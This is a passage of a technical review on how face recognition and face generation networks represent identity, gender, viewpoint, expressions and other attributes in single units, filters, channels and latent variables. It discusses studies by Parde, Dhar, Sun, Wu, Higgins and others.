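| CASIA-Net, with covered faces added to training | 78.9% | 56.6% | 88.5% |
| CASIA-Net, with both losses | 79.3% | 60.2% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 86.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50, with both losses | 94.6% | 87.9% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement in CASIA-Net appears when the ordinary network trains on the same covered faces, although Yin and colleagues credit the losses. At 1% false matches, the losses add another 0.4 points, which is less than the margin of about two points either way on the figures. The table is evidence that making filters local did not reduce performance here, although John and colleagues note in their survey that forcing each unit to represent one kind of part often does.

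### Whether local filters are the default, and what they carry

The face recognition filters that Yin and colleagues studied became local only when the network was trained to make them local. In an ordinary network with the same architecture, the filters had almost no fixed location. This may not be true of other filters in face recognition networks.

But these filters are an unfavourable case. The network averages each map into one number, which discards the position of the response, so training for identity does not push a filter to respond in a consistent place. The maps also contain both positive and negative values, so they have not passed through the kind of activation function that probably helps single units match concepts in scene classifiers. The inner convolutional layers of a face network, which Teotia and colleagues dissected, may be more local by default.

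A filter whose peak moves from image to image may still track a single concept. A filter that followed skin tone perfectly might peak on the forehead in one picture and on the chin in another, depending on the light. It would be a bad filter by the standards of Yin and colleagues but an excellent one by those of Stage I.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a local filter detects a single concept. Both losses use positions and the effect of covering a patch, and neither includes information about noses, beards or smiles. A filter that responds to lipstick, stubble and smiles, which all appear in the mouth area, can satisfy both losses as well as a filter that responds only to lipstick. Unit 142 of the gender network already showed that one place on the cheek can have two competing labels.

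There are also too many filters for each to have its own location. Each filter is active at 24 of the grid's 576 positions, so at most 24 filters could avoid overlapping. The network has 320, so about thirteen filters share each position on average, and location does not distinguish those thirteen from one another.

Yin and colleagues tested how well filters from one part of the face can identify people. They took two pictures each of 150 people and kept only the part of the embedding that came from filters whose average location lay on the nose. With one picture as the query, these filters ranked the other picture of the same person first 69% of the time, where guessing would succeed about once in 300 tries. The figures were 71% for the eyes and 58% for the mouth. A group of filters in one place thus carries enough information to identify many people, which takes much more than detecting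 a nose. The test does not show how the filters divide this information. One might follow the nose's width and another the shape of its tip, or every filter might respond to a mix of features. Some of the information may also come from outside the nose, since the deeper layers that feed the filters cover large patches of the face.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Activation Template Matching Loss for Explainable Face Recognition*, scored local filters against named parts of the face. They used a different penalty, which favors activation maps that resemble templates with no peak, one peak or two, because some parts, such as the eyes, come in pairs. It requires neither covered faces nor labels for parts. They trained three VGG-family recognition networks with and without the penalty, then computed the IoU between the strongest tenth of each map and each of seven regions: hair, forehead,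 cheeks, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. For each unit and picture, they kept the best match of the seven.

| Network | Average number of peaks (LFW) | Average best IoU (LaPa) | Verification accuracy (LFW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 3.9 | 0.164 | 92.0% |
| VGG13 with the penalty | 2.8 | 0.171 | 92.2% |
| VGG16 | 4.0 | 0.148 | 93.2% |
| VGG16 with the penalty | 3.3 | 0.163 | 94.1% |
| VGG19 | 3.0 | 0.042 | 91.0% |
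| VGG19 with the penalty | 1.7 | 0.043 | 91.8% |

LFW is Labeled Faces in the Wild, and LaPa is a collection of faces with marked landmarks. The networks recognise faces poorly by current standards, partly because Lin and colleagues deliberately left the faces unaligned. Accuracy again did not fall. The number of peaks fell clearly in every network, but the match with parts of the face, measured by IoU, barely improved. IoU rose in thirteen of fifteen comparisons across the three networks and five collections of faces, mostly by less than 0.01. The network with the fewest peaks had nearly the lowest IoU of the six, although differences between the architectures may explain this.

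Some of the units that Lin and colleagues display correspond to familiar face parts. Channel 2 responds to the mouth, channel 257 to the nose and channel 462 to both eyes. Others are just as local but respond to areas such as the one to the right of the nose (channel 124) or the one to the right of the right eye (channel 404). Lin and colleagues regard these as patterns that make sense to the network, and they may be, but a dictionary of face parts would not include them.

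## How identity, gender and viewpoint are spread over units in recognition networks

In dissection, researchers start with a unit and find the label that fits it best. They can also start with a property, such as a person's gender, and measure how well they can predict it from one unit, a few randomly chosen units or a whole layer. This second method doesn't require outlines or a concept dictionary, so it works for properties that don't correspond to a particular region of the image and for layers that have no activation maps.

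Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied the 512 units in the final layer of a 101-layer recognition network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. The values of these units make up the embedding. The journal version, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), adds a replication with a second architecture.

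### Prediction from random units

Parde and colleagues tried to predict identity, gender and viewpoint from random subsets of units. They started with 512 units and went down to 2, halving the number each time, and drew 50 random samples at each size. The test images were 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people from IJB-C, a collection of faces photographed under uncontrolled conditions.

The identity test compared nearly 31 million pairs of pictures by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random same-person pair is more similar than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The area was almost 1 with all 512 units and hardly fell until only 16 were left. It was 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two.

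A score of 0.95 from 3% of the units is striking but too low for a usable recogniser. In a search for one person among 3,000 strangers, about 150 strangers would on average look more similar to the query than another picture of the right person. The comparison also included pairs of different genders, which are easier to tell apart than two men or two women.

Parde and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender on the pictures of 3,231 people, tested it on the other 300, and repeated this until they had classified every picture. With all units, it was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "male". Accuracy fell steadily as they removed units.

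Viewpoint was the angle between the direction the face pointed and the camera, ignoring left and right because the network averages each picture's embedding with that of its mirror image. A linear regression on all 512 units predicted this angle with an average error of 7.35 degrees. According to Parde and colleagues, accurate prediction took nearly half of the units, and with 32 units the regression did no better than chance. The same 32 units would still identify people almost perfectly.

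### How much of a unit's variation each property explains

To examine units one at a time, Parde and colleagues calculated an effect size. They grouped the pictures by a property and measured how much of the variation in a unit's activation lay between the groups:

$$r^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between groups}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared differences from the mean. Identity had 3,531 groups, one per person; gender had two; and viewpoint had five, each a range of angles.

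| Property | Average $r^2$ over the 512 units | Lowest and highest unit | Units with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.691 | 0.657 and 0.761 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.0045 | about 0 and 0.041 | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.0020 | about 0 and 0.018 | 54.7% |

The $r^2$ for identity is somewhat inflated. With 3,531 identities and only about six pictures of each, even a unit with random activations would have an $r^2$ of about 3,530/22,247, or 0.16. The usual correction lowers the average from 0.69 to about 0.63, which is still far above the averages for gender and viewpoint.

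The share of units with a significant gender effect is probably also overstated. The test treats every picture as independent, but pictures of one person always have the same gender and usually produce similar activations, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of people (3,531) than to the number of pictures (22,248).

If activations follow a bell curve within each gender, an $r^2$ of 0.0045 means that the average unit responds more strongly to a random picture of its favoured gender than to one of the other gender only 54% of the time. For the best unit in the layer, this rises to 62%. Hierarchical Network Dissection can require about 60% before it labels a unit as biased towards a gender, so very few of these units would come close to that threshold.

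Units that each predict a property weakly can still predict it accurately together. If units are uncorrelated, their $r^2$ values for a property add, so a hundred average units would explain 45% of the variation in gender. The units here are nearly uncorrelated: for 95% of pairs, the correlation lies between −0.17 and 0.17, so one unit explains at most 3% of the other's variation. They can't be completely uncorrelated, because 512 average units would then explain 230% of the variation in gender, which is above the 100% limit.

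### What this implies for one concept per unit

Parde and colleagues found that accuracy in identifying people did not depend on which units they drew at random from the layer, which indicates that identity is spread over all 512 units. If only 30 of them carried all the information about identity, about 78% of random four-unit samples would contain none of the 30 and would identify people no better than chance.

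This is weaker evidence against the possibility that each unit responds to a different facial trait. Identity combines many traits. If one unit responded to nose width, another to brow height and so on, every unit would separate people to some degree, most pairs would be nearly uncorrelated, and four random units would identify people fairly well. The accuracy of small samples is therefore consistent with this possibility too.

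Given the gender results, the layer probably has no clean unit for beards, or for make-up and other traits that differ as much between men and women. Gender explains at most 4.1% of the variation in any unit in the layer. If a unit fired only on bearded faces, and 30% of the men's pictures and none of the women's showed a beard, gender would explain 16% of that unit's variation. With beards in only 10% of the men's pictures, it would still explain 4.6%. A unit for eye colour would go unnoticed, because eye colour hardly depends on gender and Parde and colleagues did not test it.

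They also considered what a neuroscientist would conclude from recording these units one by one, as researchers do with cells in a monkey's brain. Most units would respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, so they would look tuned to particular identities. None would look tuned to gender or viewpoint, and the neuroscientist might decide that the network had discarded both, although a linear classifier can recover them. In their view the units separate identities without being tuned to any, because a low activation can be as informative as a high one. (Other researchers do describe identity-selective units in a face network, among them Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*.)

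Network Dissection has the same limitation. It labels a unit using only the unit's strongest activations, so a property that slightly shifts all of the unit's activations would barely affect the label.

The subtitle of the 2020 version, "Sparseness Redefined", draws on neuroscience, where a sparse code signals something through a few highly informative units and a distributed code does so through many weakly informative ones. Identity in this network has features of both. Every unit is highly informative and a small random sample is enough to identify a face, as in a sparse code, but all 512 units take part, as in a distributed one. Gender and viewpoint have ordinary distributed codes in the same units. Parde and colleagues conclude that "sparse" and "distributed" should describe how a layer represents a particular property, not the layer as a whole.

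### Units against principal components

If single units mix the three properties, other directions in the same space might separate them. Parde and colleagues looked for such directions with principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 axes with 512 new perpendicular ones. The first new axis is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation.

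The components differed much more than the units did. Effect sizes for identity were largest in the first components. Those for gender peaked at about components 2 to 10 and 164 to 202, and those for viewpoint peaked at about 220 to 230. When Parde and colleagues predicted each property from 30 neighbouring components at a time, they predicted gender and viewpoint best in the ranges where these effect sizes were highest.

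They also calculated the direction that best separates men from women and the one that best predicts viewpoint. The gender direction lay mostly along components 150 to 200, and the viewpoint direction along those above 200. This pattern is partly due to the method, since linear classifiers and regressions give extra weight to components that vary little. Predictions from 30 components at a time don't have this problem and support the same rough order.

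Next, they compared each unit's axis with every component. All 512 units had similarly small overlaps with components of every kind, whereas a unit for viewpoint would overlap mainly with the components above 200. Each unit's squared overlaps add up to 1, so an even spread gives a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044.

An even spread also explains the effect sizes of single units. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the embeddings along component *j*, and $v_{jk}$ is the overlap of that component with unit *k*, the variance of the unit is

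$$\mathrm{Var}(x_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{512} v_{jk}^2\,\lambda_j$$

When a unit overlaps about equally with all the components, those with the largest variance contribute most to the variation in its response, and these carry identity. Viewpoint lies in components with little variance, so it hardly shows in any single unit, even if it is clear in the layer as a whole.

Randomly chosen axes would give similar results. Each would mix all the components in similar proportions, so all would have about the same effect size for identity. The units' effect sizes are also close together, all between 0.66 and 0.76. In this layer, individual units therefore seem no better for finding concepts than arbitrary mixtures of units.

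Individual components do not correspond to single concepts either. Gender appears in two separate ranges of components, and any one component can combine many traits. The components separate identity, gender and viewpoint better than the units do, which is a reason to search for directions other than the units, but they do not give a direction for each nameable trait.

### Why the final layer is a special case

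Parde and colleagues studied a fully connected layer, which has no activation maps, so their results do not directly test the convolutional units that Network Dissection scores. They also argue that any set of perpendicular axes separates identities equally well, so training is very unlikely to arrive at a set that people can name. This argument is convincing for embeddings but less so for convolutional layers, where rotating the axes made scene classifiers less interpretable. A face network could therefore have units for noses or beards in its convolutional layers but not in its embedding.

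An investigator could test this by averaging each activation map in the last convolutional layer into one number and repeating the analysis on those numbers. If gender and viewpoint again had tiny effects in every unit, the case against one concept per unit would extend to the layers that Teotia and colleagues dissected.

### Expressivity, a measure for whole sets of features

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, examined convolutional layers, but with a measure that applies to many units at once. They estimated how much information the features of two recognition networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, contain about identity, age, sex and yaw (the angle by which the head turns to the side).

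The quantity behind the measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about a property. It is hard to compute for vectors of hundreds of numbers, so Dhar and colleagues trained a small second network, $T$, to estimate it. This network receives a feature vector *f* and a value *a* of the property, for example an age, and outputs a single number. Training pushes that number up for true pairs and down for pairs in which the values have been shuffled among the pictures. Whatever $T$ has learned, the following holds:

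$$I(F;A) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[T(f,a)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(f,a)}\big]$$

Dhar and colleagues define the expressivity of the property as the value of the right-hand side at the end of training. This value is a lower bound, so a low expressivity can mean that the features contain little information about the property or that $T$ failed to find that information.

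In the final layer of both networks, age had the highest expressivity, followed by sex and then yaw. Dhar and colleagues infer that age matters most for recognising people, but they give several reasons for caution. Most pictures of a given person in IJB-C were taken within a short time, so age partly stands in for identity. An algorithm estimated the ages from the faces themselves. Age also takes many values, which leaves more uncertainty for the features to remove. A property with two equally common values can't score above log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, while age scored 1.19 in the final layer of the ResNet-101. Age could therefore rank above sex even if the features revealed everyone's sex perfectly.

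The yaw results for the ResNet-101 show how the measure varies across layers. The last column gives the error of a simple linear regression on the same features.

| Features | Expressivity of yaw | Error in predicting yaw |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 1,024 units in a middle convolutional layer | 1.36 | 11.42° |
| 42 of 2,048 units in a late convolutional layer | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| All 2,048 values of the last pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57° |
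| All 512 units of the final layer | 0.59 | 11.65° |

Dhar and colleagues take the agreement between the columns as support for expressivity, but the columns agree only partly. Between the last two rows, expressivity falls by half while the error hardly changes. The final layer may have lost information that a linear regression could not use anyway, or the information may still be there but be harder for the second network to detect.

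In the convolutional layers, a random 1% or 2% of the units predicted yaw about as well as the whole final layer did, or better. The activation maps offer a simpler explanation for this than a distributed code. Dhar and colleagues used the value at every position of each map, and a nose moves across the picture when the head turns, so a unit that responded only to noses would reveal yaw through the position of its peak. Good prediction from a few convolutional units is therefore compatible with one concept per unit, whereas weak prediction from every unit of an embedding is not.

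Dhar and colleagues also tracked the final layer during training and report that the expressivity of all three attributes peaks early and then falls, while that of identity rises. Expressivity fell clearly for yaw, from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000. For age, it rose from 1.22 after 50,000 steps to 1.39 after 100,000, then fell to 1.19 after 200,000, close to its earlier value. A recognition network evidently learns to suppress viewpoint, which varies between pictures of one person, more than age.

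Expressivity cannot show whether a single unit encodes a property, because it measures mutual information, which stays the same under any rotation of the basis. A layer with one perfect unit for yaw can therefore have the same expressivity as a layer that spreads yaw evenly over 512 units. High expressivity for age is a reason to look for age in a layer, but not to expect a single unit for it.

### How the properties fit together in one space

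Uncontrolled photographs make it hard to tell which property an embedding reflects, because some people appear mostly in profile or in poor light. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by rendering laser scans of 70 men's and 70 women's heads, each from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting. They ran the resulting 1,400 pictures through a network with the same architecture and training data as the one Parde and colleagues studied.

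Men and women occupied separate regions of the embedding space. Within each region, each person's ten pictures formed a cluster, which split into two smaller clusters by lighting. Within each of these, the five viewpoints lay in order of angle. Hill and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional map of the space, which can distort distances, so they also used linear methods to predict gender, lighting and viewpoint from all 512 dimensions. The predictions were correct 98.2% of the time for gender and 95.2% for lighting, and the average error for viewpoint was 6.3 degrees. A second network, with 320 units in its final layer, gave similar results, except that accuracy for gender was lower, at 91.0%.

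The predictions of viewpoint were trained and tested on different people, so the direction that indicates viewpoint must be much the same across people. This fits the small effect of viewpoint on single units. The network places profile and frontal pictures of the same person close together, and the small difference between them points in a consistent direction that need not align with any single unit.

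Hill and colleagues then weakened the identities by morphing each head towards the average face. At 25% of full strength, many pictures clustered by gender, lighting and viewpoint instead of by person. The area under the curve for telling people of the same gender apart fell from 1.00 to 0.74. The embeddings had also encoded lighting and viewpoint at full strength, but differences between people had a larger effect on the clustering.

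How much viewpoint information a layer retains may also depend on which other properties of the face vary. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on 2,000 computer-generated identities and studied the pooled layer just before its output. The layer's activity differed by viewpoint when they varied a face's shape, but not when they varied only its skin texture. They analysed the layer mainly through its principal components, so the result does not show whether particular units respond to shape or texture.

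### Results for more recent networks

The broad pattern holds for later recognition networks. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) examined FaceNet and four networks trained with newer objectives, using pictures of 1,965 people from CelebA. For most of the forty attributes they tested, the distances between people who shared the attribute differed from the distances between people who didn't, although the networks were trained only on identity labels. The more an attribute varied among pictures of the same person, the less influence it tended to have, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five networks, as one would expect if recognition networks mostly keep traits that stay the same from picture to picture.

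Viewpoint still affects how tightly one person's pictures cluster. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026), pose and image quality had the largest effects on this clustering, and age had the weakest and least consistent. This doesn't contradict the high expressivity of age, which mostly reflects differences between people, because the 2026 result concerns differences between pictures of the same person.

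A network may not need to discard more information about gender or viewpoint to recognize people better. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that linear models could recover gender and camera angle from networks that identify people by their bodies, and that the more accurate networks seemed to retain more of this information. The fact that expressivity fell as two face networks were trained may therefore not indicate how stronger networks compare with weaker ones.

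All three studies measure distances or use whole embeddings, so they confirm what the embeddings contain but don't show how that information is spread over individual units. The unit-by-unit measurements still come from the two architectures that Parde and colleagues tested. Two of the four recognisers that Todorov and colleagues studied in 2026 are transformers, a different family of networks, and nobody appears to have repeated the random sampling of units on a transformer recogniser.

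## Single units that do follow one facial attribute

In the embedding that Parde and colleagues studied, even the best unit responded only slightly more to one gender. Other face models have single units that follow an attribute closely. How well a one-word label describes such a unit depends on whether the unit responds only to the attribute or just more to it than to other things. If a unit's activation is 10 for bald people and 5 for anyone else with a high forehead, a threshold of 8 picks out the bald people perfectly, but "bald" is an incomplete description of the unit because it also responds to high foreheads.

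### Selective units in DeepID2+

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, trained a recognition network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 pictures of 12,000 people. They studied the 512 units of its last hidden layer, which Network Dissection could not score because the layer is fully connected. They used each unit's value alone to separate pictures with an attribute from pictures without it, or one person's pictures from everyone else's. The test pictures came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and showed people the network had not seen in training. They report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

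For some people and some attributes, the best unit reached about 97%. Choosing the best of many units inflates this figure a little, but no feature of a hand-designed image descriptor did comparably well in the same search. This result and the single output from which Diniz and Schwartz predicted eyeglasses are the best evidence that ordinary recognition training can produce a unit that tracks a nameable attribute.

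However, these units also respond to many faces without the attribute. In a validation set, the average unit was active on 57% of all pictures. If a unit fired on every bald face and on half of the others, knowing only whether it fired would give a balanced accuracy of 75%. A typical unit can therefore reach 97% only when the strength of its response is taken into account. Balanced accuracy also overstates how useful a unit is for rare attributes, as it does for the airplane unit in a scene classifier.

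Each attribute also has many informative units. When Sun and colleagues ranked units by their average activation for one person, roughly the first 200 were strongly active and those past rank 600 were rarely active. Only the units in between were uninformative. The ranking goes past 512 presumably because each unit has one value for a picture and another for its mirror image. Attributes showed the same pattern. A unit that indicates an attribute by being inactive would not be labeled with that attribute, just as a unit for bare eyes would not count as an eyeglasses unit.

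Units were selective for apparent gender, several racial categories, baldness, grey hair, children and older people. Selectivity was weak for "youth", "middle aged" and the other hair colours. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous labels and to the same person appearing in pictures at different ages or with different hair. The result for age may also arise because a single threshold can separate either end of a scale but not its middle, so even a unit that followed age perfectly would identify children and older people well but the middle-aged badly.

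The units in this layer are at or near zero for about half of all pictures, which suggests an activation function that sets each unit's negative values to zero. Such a function would tend to make training align features with individual units, which may explain why DeepID2+ has units selective for gender when the embedding of Parde and colleagues had none. It remains unclear how specific the units are. Sun and colleagues show that a unit selective for one attribute often responds little to others of the same kind, such as other hair types, but a unit selective for grey hair could also be selective for old age.

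### Units selective for expressions

If the task hypothesis is right, a recognition network should have few units for expressions. In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the Zhou and colleagues behind Network Dissection, looked for such units in VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people. They used pictures of 104 other people who each posed six expressions.

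They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in each unit's activation into parts due to expression, identity and a remainder. A unit here is one position in an activation map, and the last convolutional layer, which they tested, has 100,352 units (512 channels with maps of 14 by 14 positions). They called a unit expression-selective if expression had a significant effect (P ≤ 0.01) and identity did not. They repeated the search in a network trained on objects and in an untrained copy of VGG-Face.

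| Network | Expression-selective positions | Accuracy on everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, trained on identities | 1,259 | 29.6% |
| VGG-16, trained on objects | 835 | 23.3% |
| VGG-Face, untrained | 644 | 21.6% |

The counts are weak evidence that the networks have expression units. Even if no position responded to expression, about 1,000 of the 100,352 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance, minus those that failed the identity condition. The counts for both control networks are below 1,000, and the count for VGG-Face is not far above it.

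Selectivity can also arise without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that in networks with random weights, an average of 250 of the 43,264 positions in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Chance would account for only about 43 at the test's threshold of P < 0.001. Finding selective units in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training produced them.

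The classifier accuracies are better evidence that training on identities matters. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the selected positions' responses to the posed pictures, then tested it on everyday photographs, where guessing gives 16.7% and people reached 46.8%. On a second set of posed pictures, the classifier using VGG-Face's positions reached 67.9%, close to the 73.5% that people reached. On both sets, it tended to confuse the same expressions that people do, and on the everyday photographs neither control network produced this pattern. But the classifier used all the selected positions together, compressed into 600 components, so its accuracy doesn't show what any single position encodes.

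To describe positions one by one, Zhou and colleagues calculated a tuning value for each expression, where $\bar a_{\text{expression}}$ is the average activation for that expression, $\bar a_{\text{all}}$ the average for all pictures, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation:

$$TV = \frac{\bar a_{\text{expression}} - \bar a_{\text{all}}}{\sigma}$$

They report that almost all the selected positions preferred a single expression. With six equally common expressions, a position that fired equally on every happy face and never on any other would have a tuning value of √5, or 2.24. But if happiness is the only expression that raises a position's activation, and identity has no real effect, a value of about 0.35 is enough to pass the significance test. Expression then explains only 2% or 3% of the variation in the position's activation. So a position that passes the test responds more to happiness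 than to other expressions, but it may be far from responding only to happiness.

Single positions are also easier to match with expressions than whole channels are. In a front-view portrait, the corner of the mouth moves when a person smiles, so a filter for slanted edges may respond to smiles at one position and to the jawline at another. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* counts positions separately because those that share a filter seemed to have distinct selectivity. A label for one position would then not apply to the whole channel, and Network Dissection labels whole channels. The 1,259 positions could come from as few as seven of VGG-Face's 512 channels or be spread over all of them.

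### Filters for shapes that have no name

An investigator can also look for a unit's preferred input without a dictionary, by searching for the picture that activates it most. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation for picture *x*, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \phi(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ penalises pictures that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. John and colleagues applied this method to VGG-Face. Filters in the first six convolutional layers produced simple patterns, those in the next three more complex ones, and those in the last four facial features such as eyes and noses.

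In VGG-Face's last convolutional layer, the filters showed eyes and noses of different shapes. In a network trained to estimate head pose, the same layer's filters showed parts of the face from different angles, with little variation in shape. Both results fit the task hypothesis. John and colleagues suggest that each shape probably represents a different identity, but the layer has only 512 filters for 2,622 people, so many people must share each filter.

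These filters may be very specific and still fail Network Dissection. A filter for one kind of narrow, slightly hooked nose would get the label "nose" if its overlap were high enough, and no label if it stayed inactive for most noses. John and colleagues note that visualisations often don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. The nose filter represents one concept if any visual pattern that recurs across faces counts, but has no concept of its own if a concept must be something annotators can name and label. Its closest label is then one it shares with every other nose filter.

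The pictures are limited evidence that a filter responds to only one attribute. The search finds an input that strongly activates the filter, so if the filter responds to two unrelated features, the picture may show only one of them. John and colleagues say that a good visualisation should show all facets of a unit, and some methods add a term that rewards diverse results. John and colleagues also point out that visualising channels one at a time assumes that channels are a special basis for meaning.

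### Single channels in a face generator

The clearest cases of one unit per attribute come from StyleGAN2, a network that generates faces instead of recognising them. It turns a random vector into a second vector of 512 numbers, then converts the second vector into style parameters, each of which scales one channel in one layer. A generator for large pictures has 6,048 style parameters that act on its activation maps and 3,040 that act on the conversion to colours.

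In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) tested how changing a single style parameter affects the image. This intervention shows the parameter's effect directly, which measures of overlap or selectivity do not.

To find channels with a local effect, they calculated how much a small change in each parameter would alter each cell of a 32 by 32 grid laid over the picture. For a region *c* that covers the cells $M_c$, they set the threshold $t_{u,c}$ so that the cells most affected by channel *u* cover the same area as the region. With $G_u$ for the map of effects, the score is

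$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

A fixed activation threshold caps the IoU of large concepts, and matching the areas avoids this cap. The square in the denominator favours small regions. A channel that covers half of a 20-cell nose scores 10/400, or 0.025, while one that covers all of a 200-cell head of hair scores 0.005. A channel counted as locally active if the same region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and no other region did so more than half as often. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) qualified. Although the score favours small regions, 35% of these channels controlled clothes and 21% controlled hair.

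Wu and colleagues then looked for channels that control particular attributes from CelebA's list of forty. They removed 14 attributes that were rare in the generated pictures, subjective or too close to the average face, including both cheek labels of Unit 142, "rosy cheeks" and "5 o'clock shadow". For each of the other 26, they took 1,000 pictures with the attribute, ranked the channels by how consistently their style parameters differed from the average, and checked the top 30 by eye. For 16 attributes, including gender, smiling, lipstick and grey hair, they found at least one channel that changed the attribute without obvious side effects. The top-ranked channel did this for 14 of the 16.

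Even here, words and channels do not match one to one. The channel ranked first for "black hair" is also first for "blond hair", so it controls hair colour, for which the list has several names. "Bangs" has eight channels, each for a different style, and three of them also control a receding hairline. The earrings channel also affects gender. Wu and colleagues found no single channel for "young", but they found separate ones for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses, all of which correlate with age. This does not prove that no channel for "young" exists. The same search found no channel for arched or bushy eyebrows, but the search for local channels found one for each.

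How closely single units follow single attributes in StyleGAN2 depends on which of its internal vectors is examined. Wu and colleagues scored each vector on disentanglement (whether each number carries at most one attribute), completeness (whether each attribute depends on at most one number) and informativeness (how well the vector predicts the attributes). The highest possible score on each measure is 1.

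| Vector | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The intermediate vector and the style parameters hold nearly the same information about the attributes, but the style parameters separate the attributes much better. Wu and colleagues explain a similar gap in a second comparison by the architecture: a number in an intermediate vector affects the style parameters of a whole layer, while each style parameter affects one channel. The scores are based only on clear cases, the 2% of pictures where each attribute is strongest and the 2% where it is weakest.

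They also measured side effects by running other attribute classifiers on the edited faces. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than two earlier methods did, both of which use directions that involve many channels. The classifiers can be wrong, though. The lipstick classifier, for example, could miss lipstick on a man because it had learned to associate lipstick with women.

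### Latent variables matched to neurons

A beta-variational autoencoder (β-VAE) is another face model with nameable units. Its encoder compresses a picture into a few latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *x* is the picture and *z* the latent variables. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for departing from a standard distribution $p(z)$ in which the variables are independent, and a larger β makes the penalty heavier.

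The penalty makes the choice of axes matter because the encoder usually gives each latent variable its own level of precision. Hair length affects many pixels and a slight smile affects few, so it is more efficient to store hair length precisely and the smile roughly. The encoder can do this easily when each has its own variable. If two variables each mixed hair length with smiling, both would have to be precise, and the penalty would be higher.

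*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared such latent variables with 159 neurons in AM, a face-responsive area of the macaque brain. The monkeys had viewed 1,100 face pictures. Some latent variables changed one recognisable property of the generated faces, such as hairstyle, age or smiling. One neuron followed the latent variable for hair thickness, and another followed the one for smiling.

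Higgins and colleagues measured the match by calculating how well a single latent variable could explain each neuron's firing rate. The β-VAE did as well as a subset of the neurons themselves. The match became significantly worse when they replaced the neurons with linear mixtures of neurons. This resembles the rotation test on scene classifiers and suggests that individual neurons are a favoured basis too. In another test, the decoder produced recognisable versions of faces outside the model's training data from the activity of twelve neurons.

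The match doesn't prove that the neuron or the latent variable has only one meaning. The score allows many neurons to match one latent variable, and a variable that changed both hair length and apparent gender could match a neuron that responded to both. People name the latent variables by looking at the generated faces, which carries the same risks as naming a unit from its top images. Results also vary between training runs, even with the same β, and the networks that separated properties better also matched the neurons better.

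Comparing the two models suggests that the number of units affects which concepts have their own unit. The β-VAE had a latent variable that changed age. StyleGAN2, with thousands of channels, had none for "young" but had separate ones for wrinkles and grey hair. A model with few variables may do best to use a single variable for properties that usually occur together, while a larger model has enough to represent them separately.

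### Whether the separation carries over to recognition

StyleGAN2 and the β-VAE both have to reproduce everything visible in a face. A generator that can't vary the smile independently of the hair will miss many of the faces in its training set. A recognition network can discard the smile and combine hair, skin and bone structure in any mixture that separates people. It also lacks StyleGAN2's separate control of each channel and the β-VAE's separate precision for each latent variable, both of which favour particular axes. Activation functions give its hidden layers some preference for the units' axes, but this is a weaker reason to expect one attribute per unit.

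Higgins and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing the β-VAE with other models. The β-VAE matched the neurons better than an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder without the heavier penalty, a classifier with the same encoder, and VGG, a deep network trained with labels. They concluded that neither the architecture, the training data nor any single part of the objective is enough to produce the match.

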